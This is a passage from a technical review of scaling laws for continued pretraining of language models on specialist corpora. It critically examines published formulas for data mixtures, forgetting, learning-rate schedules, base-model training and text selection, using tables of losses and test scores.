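|---|---|---|---|
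| 25% | 1.556 | 0.008 | 16 billion |
| 33% | 1.539 | 0.011 | 23 billion |
| 50% | 1.512 | 0.017 | 47 billion |
| 75% | 1.484 | 0.032 | about 100 billion |
| 100% | 1.463 | 0.149 | never |

The tolerance alone would allow a finance share of over 75%. Going from 33% to 75% lowers the finance loss by 0.054 nats and raises the general loss by only 0.022. Most developers who want a finance model would probably accept that trade-off, but the critical ratio of 29.8% rules it out because the general loss, though only slightly higher, is still rising when the run stops. The critical ratio, which Gu and colleagues call optimal, is optimal only for someone who cares more about the direction of the general loss than its size.

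The power laws for the ratio also break down outside the fitted range. For runs shorter than about 2.5 billion tokens, all four give a negative ratio. The law for the 460-million-parameter model exceeds 100% at a little over 200 billion tokens. The law for the 3.1-billion-parameter model never exceeds 84%, although Gu and colleagues argue that the ratio should approach 100% as the run grows.

Gu and colleagues attribute the higher ratios of larger models to capacity, since more parameters can hold new knowledge without displacing old. Another possible explanation is that the larger models were less thoroughly trained for their size. Every model saw the same 200 billion general tokens, which is about 435 tokens per parameter for the smallest and 65 for the largest, and Wang and colleagues found that less thoroughly trained models recover their general loss more easily. Either way, the method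 can't forecast the ratio for a large model from small ones, as Gu and colleagues acknowledge. By contrast, *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* reports that mixes chosen from small runs beat grid search on much larger models, but it covers training from scratch, where there is no existing model to protect.

Gu and colleagues did not measure task scores, which they list as a limitation.

### How much general text prevents forgetting

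A formula for the general loss can include the base model's starting loss, which the mixture law omits. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, fitted one to 1,500 runs. Their "finetuning" is next-word training on raw text, so it counts as CPT. The runs covered models of 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters, twelve kinds of text, and 300,000 to 30 million specialist tokens, which the models saw repeatedly until the specialist loss stopped improving:

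$$L_{\text{gen}} = L_{\text{gen}}^0 + A\,\frac{D^{\beta}}{\left((1+Bp)N\right)^{\alpha}} + E$$

D is the number of distinct specialist tokens, N the number of parameters, and p the share of general text, which ranged from 0 to 5%. Forgetting grows with the amount of specialist text and shrinks with model size. The factor 1 + Bp converts general text into an equivalent increase in parameters. For US court opinions B is 263, so adding 1% general text reduces forgetting as much as making the model 3.6 times larger, and cuts the middle term by about 63%. For synthetic mathematics problems, which look very unlike web text, B is over 9,000.

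Bethune and colleagues fitted the formula on models of up to 334 million parameters and 3 million tokens, then used it to forecast results for larger models with up to 30 million tokens. Their forecasts of the general loss had an average error of 0.83%. As a rule of thumb, they suggest including 1% general text to avoid forgetting.

That rule should not be applied to runs of billions of tokens. If the formula holds that far, increasing the specialist text from 30 million to 10 billion tokens multiplies the forgetting term by about eight with the exponent for court opinions. Larger experiments show that 1% general text would be too little. In *Replay on Demand*, Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026) continued training Nemotron-Nano-12B, an Nvidia model, on legal text with 10% general text mixed in. The model's general loss rose by 0.125 nats, more than Que's cap in the chemistry test or Gu's tolerance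 would allow, and its scores on general multiple-choice tests fell by 6.7 points.

They also trained three models on German text, with no general text and with 32%, keeping the total number of tokens the same.

| Model | General share | German loss | Rise in general loss | Fall in general test scores, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0% | 1.793 | 0.419 | 10.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32% | 1.807 | 0.019 | 3.9 |
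| Nemotron-30B | 0% | 1.812 | 0.437 | 5.0 |
| Nemotron-30B | 32% | 1.818 | 0.130 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0% | 1.777 | 0.483 | 9.1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 32% | 1.753 | 0.027 | 4.4 |

The German loss changes little, and for the largest model it is lower with a third less German text. The general loss changes a great deal. As in the chemistry runs, including general text limits forgetting with little effect on the specialist loss. The 35-billion-parameter model also forgot more than the 9-billion-parameter one when trained on German alone, which doesn't fit the idea that larger models forget less.

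The Qwen results with 32% general text are a problem for any method that caps the general loss. Both models' general loss ended within 0.03 nats of its starting value, well inside Gu's tolerance, but they still lost about four points on general tests. Thede and colleagues attribute this to the general text, which came from Nvidia's training data because Qwen's is not public. The loss on that text was a poorer guide to the abilities Qwen had to keep. Most organizations that download an open model also lack access to its training data.

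They also question whether the share of general text should stay fixed for a whole run. Their method, Replay on Demand, draws twice as many texts as it needs at each step and trains on the half with the highest scores. A specialist text's score is how far its loss exceeds that of a reference model already trained on the specialist corpus, and a general text's score is how far its loss has risen since the start of training. The mix therefore contains almost no general text early on, when the model has forgotten nothing, and 19 to 32% near the end. On the legal run, this gave the same legal loss as a fixed 10% share of general text, but general loss rose by 0.071 nats instead of 0.125 and test scores fell by 4.9 points instead of 6.7. The method requires an extra training run for the reference model, although a 4-billion-parameter model worked well as the reference for a 9-billion-parameter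 one.

### A limited stock of specialist text

A developer may have plenty of general text but only a fixed amount of specialist text. The question is then how much general text to add, if the aim is only to lower the specialist loss. If the specialist stock is D_d and its share is r, the run has D_d/r tokens in total, and the mixture law becomes

$$L_d = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B\,r^{\eta+\beta}}{D_d^{\beta}} + \frac{C}{(r+\varepsilon)^{\gamma}}$$

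As r rises, the third term grows and the last one shrinks, so the loss can be lowest at some r below 100%. Que and colleagues tested this with 5 billion tokens of music and the 1.8-billion-parameter model. They fitted the law only to measurements with less than 2 billion music tokens, to imitate a developer who has not yet done the long run. The fitted law predicted the lowest loss, 0.7328, at a music share of 73.2%.

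| Music share | Measured music loss | Total tokens, billions |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.7486 | 25.0 |
| 33% | 0.7495 | 15.2 |
| 50% | 0.7448 | 10.0 |
| 67% | 0.7402 | 7.5 |
| 69% | 0.7387 | 7.2 |
| 71% | 0.7391 | 7.0 |
| 73.2% | 0.7309 | 6.8 |
| 75% | 0.7339 | 6.7 |
| 77% | 0.7336 | 6.5 |
| 80% | 0.7398 | 6.3 |

The predicted share did have the lowest loss, but all ten losses lie within 0.019 nats of each other. The loss drops by 0.008 between 71% and 73.2%, nearly half of the full range. A smooth curve would not fall that steeply so close to its minimum, so much of the drop must be noise. The five losses from 69% to 77% scatter by about 0.0035 around their average, and 73.2% beats 75% and 77% by less than that. Que and colleagues give only one result per share, so the noise can't be measured directly from repeated runs. The results do support the weaker conclusion that shares around 75% beat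 shares of 50% and below, which also take more compute to train.

The forecast itself is also hard to reconcile with the fitting procedure. For the lowest loss to fall below a share of 100%, C has to be smaller than B(η+β)(1+ε)^(γ+1)/(γD_d^β). But the procedure forces C to be larger than C₀, which contains the smallest token count in the runs, D_min = 0.131 billion. The two conditions are compatible only if

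$$D_d < D_{\min}\left(1+\frac{\beta}{\eta}\right)^{1/\beta} < e \cdot D_{\min} \approx 0.36 \text{ billion tokens}$$

The music stock was 14 times that. A law fitted the way Que and colleagues describe would give 100% music as the best share, so they presumably relaxed the condition for this test. They tried no share above 80%, so the experiment can't show whether adding general text helped.

Adding general text to the training data can lower the loss on specialist text when specialist text is so scarce that the model starts to memorize it. Bethune and colleagues saw this with 900,000 tokens of company emails. Memorization should not be a concern with 5 billion tokens seen once each.

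A small difference in loss can still correspond to a large number of training tokens. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* measures the waste from a badly chosen mix as the fraction of training tokens that the best mix would have saved. In the invented example used earlier for the mixture law, doubling the tokens at a 90% share lowered the loss by 0.004 nats. On a curve that flat, a mix that is 0.004 nats worse than the best one wastes about half the run. A developer might equally conclude that the second half of the run lowers the loss too little to be worth paying for.

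### Model size at a fixed budget

Training takes roughly 6ND operations for N parameters and D tokens, so with a fixed budget a larger model gets less text. At a fixed share the mixture law turns into the Chinchilla formula, and the best size for a budget of C operations is

$$N_{\text{opt}} = G\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}, \qquad G = \left(\frac{\alpha A}{\beta B}\right)^{1/(\alpha+\beta)}$$

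Que and colleagues applied this method to a mix of half legal and half general text, with a budget of 5 × 10¹⁹ operations, about half the compute of the chemistry run. Their fit gave an exponent of 0.625 and a G of 4.13, with parameters and tokens counted in billions. According to this fit, the best model would have 15.5 billion parameters and train on 0.54 billion tokens. They tested the nearest available size, 14 billion parameters, against the three sizes from the original runs.

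| Parameters, billions | Tokens, billions | Legal loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16.6 | 1.492 |
| 1.8 | 4.6 | 1.421 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 1.355 |
| 14 | 0.59 | 1.307 |

The loss falls with every increase in model size, which would happen whether the best size were 15.5 billion parameters, 50 billion, or bigger were always better. Showing an optimum requires a larger model that does worse. Que and colleagues did not test a larger model, although they used the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen-1.5 to filter their validation texts.

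The predicted optimum near 15.5 billion parameters is doubtful. The formula produces it because it overstates the loss of very short training runs, which makes a large model with little new text look worse than it is. A 72-billion-parameter base model predicts legal text fairly well before any CPT, and its earlier training costs the developer nothing. If the formula started from each base model's own loss, the best choice might be the largest model available. The limit on size would then be the cost of running the model, which is about 3.5 times higher per token at 14 billion parameters than at 4 billion.

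### Company filings

*The Data Efficiency Frontier of Financial Foundation Models*, a December 2025 study by Jesse Ponnock, shows what a developer with a small budget can learn. Ponnock collected ten years of annual reports, quarterly reports and proxy statements from 1,000 US companies and kept only the narrative passages, which came to 400 million tokens. He then trained two Llama-3.2 models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, on all of this text, with no general text mixed in. Each model took under ten hours to train on a single processor.

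The loss on held-out filings fell modestly for both models, mostly within the first 200 million tokens. The loss on Wikipedia text varied by only about 0.01, which Ponnock treats as noise. So there was no sign of forgetting, even with no general text in the training mix, a condition under which the Qwen and Nemotron models forgot a lot. The run was short, and its learning rate was a sixth of Que and colleagues' starting rate. Such a run changes the model little, which may explain both the small gains and the stable general loss. Ponnock instead attributes the small gains to the regular language of company filings, which leaves the model little to learn.

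Ponnock then projected how many tokens of filings larger models would need for a comparable relative improvement.

| Model size, billions of parameters | Projected tokens of filings, billions |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.4 (the actual run) |
| 7 | 1–2 |
| 13 | 2–4 |
| 32 | 4–8 |
| 70 | 8–15 |

The projected amounts grow roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, but the experiment provides no evidence for this. Both models received the same 400 million tokens, and the larger one gained slightly more from them. A line can always be drawn exactly through two model sizes, and this one is extended to a model 23 times larger than the bigger of the two, so the 70-billion row is best read as a guess. Ponnock, like Gu and colleagues, did not measure task scores, and leaves that to future work.

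For comparison with a real run at 70 billion parameters, Siriwardhana, McQuade and colleagues (2024), in *Domain Adaptation of Llama3-70B-Instruct through Continual Pre-Training and Model Merging*, trained Meta's 70-billion-parameter chat model on company filings mixed with a little over 1% general text. After 20 billion tokens, perplexity was lower on filings and on all five general collections they tested, which ranged from Wikipedia to source code. The run would easily have met any cap on general loss, yet the model's scores fell on all four general test suites they used.

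Starting from a chat model probably accounts for part of this. Its earlier training on conversations tends to make it worse at predicting raw text, so training on almost any raw text would lower its perplexity while weakening its ability to follow instructions. Siriwardhana and colleagues recovered much of the lost ability by merging the new model's parameters with those of the original chat model. The merged model had a slightly higher perplexity on filings than the unmerged one but did better on two tests of numerical reasoning about financial documents.

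## Forecasts for new fields, base models, schedules and texts

A fitted mixture law describes one field, one family of base models, one learning-rate schedule and one way of drawing text from the corpus. If any of these changes, the developer has to fit the law again on a new set of training runs. Five extensions are meant to avoid this refit. Each adds a variable for whatever has changed, so a developer can measure or look up a few numbers and reuse constants from other people's runs.

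### A new field

Que and colleagues extended the mixture law to fields outside the fit by adding one term:

$$L = L_{mix}(N,D,r) + \frac{F}{K^{\mu}}$$

L_mix is the mixture law, and K is a number for each field, meant to capture how easily a model learns it. F and μ are new fitted constants, and all fields share the other constants. K comes from a short training run:

$$K = \frac{w_1}{k_1} + w_2 k_2$$

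Here k₁ is the loss after 1,000 steps, k₂ is the fall in loss over the first 5,000 steps, and w₁ and w₂ are fitted weights. For a new field, the developer trains for 5,000 steps (655 million tokens), calculates K and takes everything else from the other fields. Que and colleagues estimate that this takes about 1% of the usual compute, which is plausible, since 5,000 steps is 2.5% of one of their full runs and they made 27 full runs per field. But some developers don't have 655 million tokens of text. Ponnock's whole collection of company filings had 400 million. Que and colleagues also don't specify the model size or specialist share for the short run, although both affect k₁ and k₂.

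Que and colleagues are inconsistent about whether a low or a high K means an easier field. They assume in a footnote that it is a low K, but in their formula the loss falls as K rises, and in the accompanying text they treat a high K as the mark of a learnable field. The footnote is probably a slip, because K is defined so that a low early loss and a fast fall in loss both raise it when the weights are positive.

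They tested each of four definitions of K by fitting all six fields together, and by fitting four fields and forecasting the other two, for all 15 possible pairs. The table gives R² for the domain loss. The quantity k₃ measures how quickly the early fall in loss slows down.

| Definition of K | All six fields fitted | Two fields left out |
|---|---|---|
| w₁/k₁ | 0.946 | 0.586 |
| w₂k₂ | 0.853 | 0.587 |
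| w₁/k₁ + w₂k₂ (chosen) | 0.992 | 0.861 |
| w₁/k₁ + w₂k₂ + w₃/k₃ | 0.993 | 0.676 |

The 0.99 is weaker evidence than it looks. K is constant within a field, so the new term only raises or lowers the floor, and the fit has to match just one floor per field. Four independent constants control those floors: E, F, μ and the ratio of the two weights. A fit to four fields can therefore usually match all four floors even if K is meaningless. Adding k₃ gives five constants for four floors, which is probably why that version did best on all six fields and much worse on fields left out.

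The size of the error behind an R² of 0.86 depends on how Que and colleagues calculated it, which they don't explain. If they compared the errors with the spread of losses inside one field, the typical error would be about 0.03 nats for a field like the legal one. If they pooled the two left-out fields, the error could easily exceed 0.1 nats, because losses in different fields can be a whole nat apart. R² for the general loss was 0.99 in both tests, but the general corpus was the same throughout. The paper's only plots of forecasts for left-out fields, music and chemistry, show this general loss.

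The bigger weakness is that K changes only the curve's floor, so the law predicts the same benefit from extra text, or from a higher specialist share, in every field. For a base model trained on a lot of code and very little chemistry, the law would predict the same gain from another billion tokens of either. Yet k₂ is only useful for telling fields apart if their losses fall at different speeds.

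A developer who has made the short run does not need K. With the invented constants used earlier for the mixture law, a 4-billion-parameter model at a 90% specialist share should have a loss of 1.346 after 5,000 steps and 1.318 after 10 billion tokens. If the measured loss after the short run is 1.400, the developer can raise the floor by 0.054 and forecast 1.372 for the long run. This method uses a measured loss and needs none of F, μ, w₁ and w₂. It still takes the shape of the curve from other fields, so the forecast of a further 0.028 fall is reliable only to the extent that the new field resembles them.

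### Hospital text from web text

Han, Saria and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Scaling Laws*, tried to forecast the scaling law for hospital discharge summaries from a law fitted on web pages. They treat the hospital text as a damaged copy of the web text. Their added variable is the information resolution ρ, the fraction of the information useful for predicting the next token that survives the damage:

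$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\,\rho^{-\nu} + E + \kappa(1-\rho)$$

With ρ = 1, this is the Chinchilla formula. When ρ is lower, the model needs more text for the same precision (the factor ρ^(−ν)), and the floor rises by κ(1−ρ), which more text cannot remove. The general formula raises 1−ρ to a power, which is 1 in this application.

To make the forecast, Han and colleagues first trained small models from scratch on OpenWebText, an open collection of web pages, and repeated this after merging tokens to destroy increasing amounts of information. This gave a floor of 2.80, an exponent β of 0.33, a ν of 0.19 and a κ of 2.61. They then estimated ρ with gzip, a file compressor. Discharge summaries are full of templates and recurring phrases, so they compress to a smaller fraction of their size than web pages do, and the ratio of the two fractions was 0.54. Putting this ratio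 into the formula gives a floor of 2.80 + 2.61 × (1 − 0.54) = 4.00.

To check, they trained models on the summaries and fitted the law directly. The measured floor was 4.41. Two other ways of estimating ρ did worse.

| Estimate of ρ | ρ | Forecast floor | Error in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (web-text floor kept) | 1.00 | 2.80 | 1.61 |
| Size of the vocabulary | 0.71 | 3.56 | 0.86 |
| Predictability of three-token sequences | 0.57 | 3.92 | 0.49 |
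| Compression with gzip | 0.54 | 4.00 | 0.41 |

The paper's headline result, that it recovers the exponent β to within 3%, doesn't show whether the method works, because the web-text exponent was already that close. The forecast was 0.321, the measured value 0.325 and the web-text value 0.33. At a fixed ρ the formula doesn't change β at all, as Han and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix. The small shift comes from refitting the Chinchilla formula to the forecast curve.

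The main test is how well the method predicts the floor, and the result is mixed. The method covers three-quarters of the distance between the web-text floor and the measured floor, and two rival formulas cover less. But its prediction is still off by 0.41 nats, or a factor of 1.5 in perplexity. Matching the measured floor would require a ρ of 0.38, and none of the three estimates was near that. Han and colleagues calculate that a 10% error in ρ moves the floor by 0.14 nats, which could be as large as the entire gain from domain training. They could tell which estimate was best only because they had measured the true floor, which a hospital using the method to avoid training runs would not know.

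The formula also gives a higher loss to text that compresses well, even though such text is easier to predict. This is because it treats the new corpus as damaged context for predicting the same next tokens, but the tokens to predict change with the corpus. The measured floor was indeed higher than for web pages. However, a floor of 4.41 is a perplexity of about 82, and it is hard to believe that no model could do better on templated notes. The floor more likely reflects the limits of small models trained from scratch on that text.

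The main obstacle for a developer planning CPT is that these models were trained from scratch. The law therefore has no starting loss, and the test does not show how a model already trained on English would perform on discharge summaries. Han and colleagues also warn that the estimate of ρ may fail when the new corpus contains information missing from the old one, which seems likely for drug names and laboratory abbreviations. They consider transfer from ordinary text to source code doubtful.

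### The learning-rate schedule

The mixture law leaves out the learning-rate schedule, so it probably overstates the loss of a run planned to be short. The formula of Wang and colleagues contains the whole schedule:

$$L = L_0 + \frac{A}{(S_{pre}+S)^{\alpha}} - C_1 Q_{pre} - C_2 Q + B\left(1-(1+kS)^{-\beta}\right)$$

S is, as before, the sum of the learning rates during CPT, and S_pre is the same sum for the base model's original training. Q and Q_pre measure how much the learning rate has decayed in each stage:

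$$Q = \sum_{i}\sum_{j\le i}(\eta_{j-1}-\eta_j)\,\lambda^{\,i-j}$$

Here η_j is the learning rate at step j. Each cut in the rate adds to Q at that step and adds smaller amounts at later steps, with λ setting how fast the effect fades. Q is included because a high learning rate makes the parameters overshoot, and a cut lets them settle, so the loss drops quickly. With a constant learning rate, Q is zero.

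The last term is the effect of changing the text, which Wang and colleagues call the distribution shift. B is positive for the general loss, which rises when the text changes, and negative for the specialist loss.

To separate the shift from the decay, they trained 106-million-parameter models on web text and switched them to a specialist collection at different points, keeping the learning rate constant. From each model's loss curve, they subtracted that of a model that never switched. The resulting curves coincided regardless of when the switch came. In these runs, the shift depended on the two kinds of text and the number of CPT steps, but not on how long the base model had trained.

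With decaying schedules added, the formula fitted the specialist losses with an R² of 0.9993 and the general losses with 0.994. Wang and colleagues used the fitted constants to forecast runs with schedules left out of the fit. The forecast and measured curves nearly coincide in their plots, but the researchers report no error in nats, so it's hard to tell how accurately the formula would predict a gain of a few hundredths of a nat.

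Their most useful test for a developer used a model they had not trained. They continued training Meta's Llama-3.2-1B on legal documents without knowing its original training text or schedule. They used ordinary web text as a stand-in for the general corpus, treated S_pre as another constant to fit, and assumed that Meta had lowered the learning rate to zero. After they fitted the formula to the early part of the run, it closely matched the later part for both losses. This test needs only a record of the loss from the beginning of the run, without a sweep of model sizes.

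The formula can also help in choosing a base model. A model whose learning rate had not fully decayed reached a lower specialist loss after CPT than a fully decayed one, whether CPT continued at the final learning rate of the original training or raised it again. Most developers release fully decayed models because these score better on benchmarks, but Wang and colleagues recommend also releasing a less decayed version. A higher peak learning rate during CPT lowers the specialist loss faster but also raises the general loss faster.

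A developer may want to forecast the loss on text that differs from the training text, such as a law firm that trains on public court documents but wants the loss on its own contracts. Wang and colleagues found that the loss on several other text collections, including mathematics web pages and books, was close to a weighted sum of the general and specialist losses. The firm could estimate the two weights from a few measurements on its contracts during the run, then forecast the contract loss from the general and specialist losses. Wang and colleagues warn that the approximation may fail for some specialist corpora and some kinds of text.

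Model size and mixture ratio need more careful treatment. The shift stayed the same in nats across the small models that Wang and colleagues trained. If this also held for large models, a larger model would have the same rise in general loss from a lower starting loss, so its loss would increase proportionally more. Thede and colleagues' German-only runs roughly fit this, but Bethune and colleagues' forgetting law does not. Wang and colleagues stress that their conclusion is an assumption beyond the sizes they trained.

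To account for the mixture ratio, they multiply the shift by an exponential function of the specialist share. With the constants they print for the specialist loss, the shift at 100% specialist text would be 18 times as large as at 50%, but in the chemistry and German results the share made little difference. One constant probably has the wrong sign. With the sign reversed, the shift at 50% is 94% of the shift at 100%. Refitting this version would be safer than copying the printed constants.

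### The base model's earlier training

Two models of the same size can be very different starting points for CPT, depending on how much text each has read. Chinchilla read 20 tokens per parameter. Goffinet, Bergsma and colleagues (2025), in *PTPP-Aware Adaptation Scaling Laws*, add this ratio, pre-training tokens per parameter or PTPP, to the mixture law. With P for the ratio, their fullest version is

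$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B\,r^{\eta}}{D^{b(P)}} + \frac{C}{(r+\varepsilon)^{\gamma}} + \frac{F}{P^{\theta}}, \qquad b(P) = \beta\left(1 - g\,\frac{P^{\zeta}}{1+P^{\zeta}}\right)$$

The term F/P^θ lowers the loss floor as the base model's earlier training increases. The exponent b(P) changes how quickly new text lowers the loss, and if ζ is positive, a more thoroughly trained base model learns more slowly from each new token. Of two simpler versions, one keeps only the floor term and the other keeps only the changing exponent. In all of these versions, r is the share of old text in the mix, even when the formula forecasts the loss on the new text, so it moves in the opposite direction from r in the mixture law for specialist loss.

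Goffinet and colleagues trained models of 241 million to 8.1 billion parameters on English and Arabic, then continued training them on French with 10, 25 or 50% of the old text mixed in. They fitted the formulas to base models trained on 15 and 31 tokens per parameter and forecast the losses for base models trained on 279. They repeated the fit with 20 added measurements from the smallest model at 279 tokens per parameter. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the loss.

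| Formula | French | French, with 20 measurements | English and Arabic | English and Arabic, with 20 measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor changes with P | 2.08 | 0.86 | 1.18 | 1.14 |
| Exponent changes with P | 1.83 | 0.82 | 2.27 | 0.90 |
| Both change | 0.67 | 0.74 | 4.65 | 1.14 |
| Mixture law fitted at 15 and 31 | 3.43 | | 3.91 | |

Taking the base model's earlier training into account cuts the error from 3.43% to 0.67%, or from 0.062 to 0.012 nats at a French loss of 1.8. When Goffinet and colleagues fitted the plain mixture law directly to the runs at 279, its error on those runs was only 0.16% for French. So the form of the mixture law worked for each base model, and the larger error came from reusing constants across base models.

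The version that did best on French did worst on English and Arabic, even worse than the plain mixture law. I suspect this happened because two values of P are too few.

The floor depends on three constants, E, F and θ, but the runs at 15 and 31 give only two floors to fit them to. The exponent has the same problem with its constants, β, g and ζ. Many combinations of constants fit the early runs equally well but give different forecasts at 279, a ninefold jump from 31. The 20 extra measurements brought all three versions to an error of about 1% or less on both kinds of text, so relying on extra measurements seems much safer than relying on the choice of formula.

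Those measurements are harder to get with downloaded models. Goffinet and colleagues had a small model trained on 279 tokens per parameter, the same ratio as the large one. Developers who release a family of models often train every size on the same text, as Gu and colleagues did, so the smaller models have higher ratios. Some developers don't publish the amount of training text.

Goffinet and colleagues use the formulas to plan a run for their 8.1-billion-parameter model that keeps French loss at or below 1.8 and raises English and Arabic loss by at most 2%. The formulas give a smallest run of 8.9 tokens per parameter, or 72 billion tokens, of which 34% are old text. They report no training run that followed this plan. For each loss, they also used the version of the formula that had done best at 279, and a developer could not have known beforehand which version that would be. As with the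 mixture law, a developer would also have to measure the loss before CPT.

The base models had trained on English and Arabic, so learning French was a bigger change than learning a professional field written in English. The gain to forecast for such a field is probably smaller too. An error of 0.012 nats hardly matters when a model is learning French, but it could be a large part of the gain from training on company filings. Goffinet and colleagues expect their approach to carry over to other fields and list this as future work.

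Two papers give further evidence that earlier training matters in professional fields. *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025) includes the base model's training tokens as a separate variable in its scaling law for CPT on code and mathematics. A formula that joined pretraining and CPT smoothly, as if the text had never changed, had typical errors of 0.021 on code and 0.024 on mathematics, larger than those of the paper's law. *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains* (2026) uses models below 2.7 billion parameters to fit a law in both token budgets, and forecasts the losses at 2.7 billion with an R² close to 1.

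These results are hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' finding that the shift does not depend on when the switch comes. Their base models may have been trained too little for the difference to appear. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that very long training eventually makes a model worse at learning new text, and that larger models reach this point later, but still reach it. The number of tokens per parameter also doesn't reflect other choices in the original training. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026), base models trained with stronger weight decay, a setting that shrinks the parameters slightly at every step, did better after fine-tuning, and a base model's performance did not fully predict how well it would adapt. None of the five extensions includes weight decay.

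### The choice of text

The formulas so far treat all the text in a specialist corpus as equally useful. *Perplexity-Aware Data Scaling Law* drops that assumption. A text with very low perplexity under the base model has little to teach it, and a text with very high perplexity may be garbled or too hard, so the most useful texts should lie in between. The added variables are the mean m and the variance v of the perplexities of the chosen texts:

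$$L = E + \frac{c}{m^{\,a_0+a_1 v}\; v^{\,b_0+b_1 m}\; D^{\delta}}$$

The other letters are fitted constants. An earlier version fixed the exponents of m and v, so the loss could only rise or only fall as each increased. The measured losses did neither, and the interaction between m and v lets the formula have a lowest point.

The researchers, at Ant Group and Zhejiang University, drew subsets of PubMed, a collection of medical research papers, with different means and variances. They trained Qwen3 models on these subsets, fitted the formula to 90% of them and checked it on the other 10%. The measured losses lay close to the forecast curves for the two model sizes checked, 0.6 and 14 billion parameters. The paper doesn't give an R², the number of subsets or the number of tokens. All the subsets came from one corpus, and their mean perplexities ranged only from about 11 to 16, so the check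 is little evidence of how well the formula would work on clinical notes or another field.

The formula's lowest point gives the target mean and variance of perplexity for the training set. An algorithm splits the corpus into chunks, starts with the chunk whose perplexity is closest to the target mean, and keeps adding whichever chunk brings the set's mean and variance closest to the target, until it reaches the token budget. Measuring the perplexities takes one pass of the base model over the corpus, but finding the target takes a training run for every subset in the fit.

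Because D multiplies the perplexity terms, the formula gives the same best mean and variance for any amount of text, a prediction the researchers did not test. A developer with ten times as much text would get the same recommended blend, although a model that has already learned from the medium-difficulty papers might do better with harder ones.

Unlike the other four, this study also measured task scores. It compared the 14-billion-parameter base model with four versions trained on PubMed text chosen in different ways.

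| Training text | Final test loss | Average of ten medical tests | Average of three general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | | 69.3 | 84.2 |
| Random | highest | 71.3 | 83.9 |
| Low perplexity | second highest | 71.2 | 84.0 |
| High perplexity | second lowest | 70.6 | 83.9 |
| Chosen with the formula | lowest | 72.5 | 84.2 |

The text chosen with the formula gave the lowest loss and the highest medical average, about 1.2 points above random text. Most of that lead comes from two of the ten tests. On GPQA-Med, the base model and the other three trained models all scored 57.89, while the model trained on the chosen text scored 63.16. Those percentages match 11 and 12 right answers out of 19, so the difference is probably one question, which accounts for about 0.5 points of the lead. DiagnosisArena, a test of diagnostic reasoning, accounts for nearly as much, with a rise from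 56.4 to 61.1. On the other eight tests, the average lead over random text was 0.3 points.

DiagnosisArena also accounts for most of the overall benefit of CPT. Random PubMed text raised the DiagnosisArena score by 15 points and the other nine scores by an average of 0.6. A hospital that needs a model for something other than diagnosis from written cases should expect a much smaller gain than the overall average.

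The order of the losses does not match the order of the scores. Among the texts not chosen with the formula, high-perplexity text gave the lowest loss but also the lowest medical average, and random text gave the highest of both. The gaps are small and the study reports only one score for each model, so this may be noise, but it still shows that a lower forecast loss doesn't guarantee a better choice of text.

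*Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) avoids separate pilot runs by fitting a scaling law while the model trains. In this law, the loss on each kind of text depends on the number of tokens seen so far from every kind, with a fitted weight for how much a token of one kind helps with another. The method refits the law every 1,000 iterations and uses it to help choose further text. This took less than 5% of the training time for a model of 124 million parameters and less than 1% for one of 1.3 billion.

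### Measurements before using any of the five

Before training, a developer should measure the base model's loss on held-out specialist text and on general text. The held-out text should come from patients or clients who do not appear in the training text, because records often repeat whole passages. The developer should then train the actual model for a few thousand steps at the planned learning rate and mixture ratio, recording both losses often. This short run shows the starting loss, how fast the loss falls early on, and how much the general loss first jumps. If there is enough compute, repeating the run with the texts in a different order shows how much the loss varies by chance. A forecast gain smaller than that variation is too small to base a decision on.

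Each extension needs something more.

| Extension | Further measurement on the actual model and corpus | Reason to reject the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| New field (K) | Loss after 1,000 and 5,000 steps | The loss falls much faster or slower between these points than the law forecasts |
| Web text to hospital text (ρ) | Compression of both corpora, and a few small models trained on the new one | The small models' losses are far from the forecast |
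| Learning-rate schedule | Loss throughout short runs with a constant and a decaying rate | A fit to the first half of a run misses the second half |
| Earlier training (P) | The base model's training tokens per parameter, and about 20 losses from a small model with the same ratio | The developer of the base model has not published the token count, or no small model with that ratio exists |
| Choice of text (m and v) | Perplexity of every candidate text, and short runs on several subsets | Random text does as well on the tests that matter to the user |

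Of these, the schedule formula requires the least from a developer with one downloaded model and one corpus, since its data come from the run itself. If the forecast from a short run at a constant learning rate is favorable, the developer can continue that run as the full run and lower the rate at the end.

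## Converting a loss forecast into a task score

Every formula so far forecasts a loss. Forecasting a task score requires a second fit, from loss to score, on models where both are known. For general models trained on the same text, such a fit can closely predict the average score across many tests. CPT changes the training text, and very few experiments show whether the fit still holds afterwards.

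### The form of the curve

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 models of 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They plotted each model's average error on a set of tests against its validation loss, and the error fell faster and faster as the loss came down. Written for the score y (the share of right answers) and the loss x, their formula is

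$$y = a\,e^{cx} + b$$

The constants a, b and c come from the fit, and c is negative. A model with a very high loss scores about b, which on a multiple-choice test should be about the score from guessing. A plot of the score against e^(cx) is a straight line, so researchers often describe such scores as linear in a transformed loss.

The exponential makes some intuitive sense for tests that require an exact answer. A model with perplexity P gives each token of the right answer a probability of roughly 1/P. Its chance of producing all ℓ tokens is then about P^(−ℓ), or e^(−ℓx), which is the formula with a = 1, b = 0 and c = −ℓ. Fitting all three constants lets the formula describe an average over many kinds of test.

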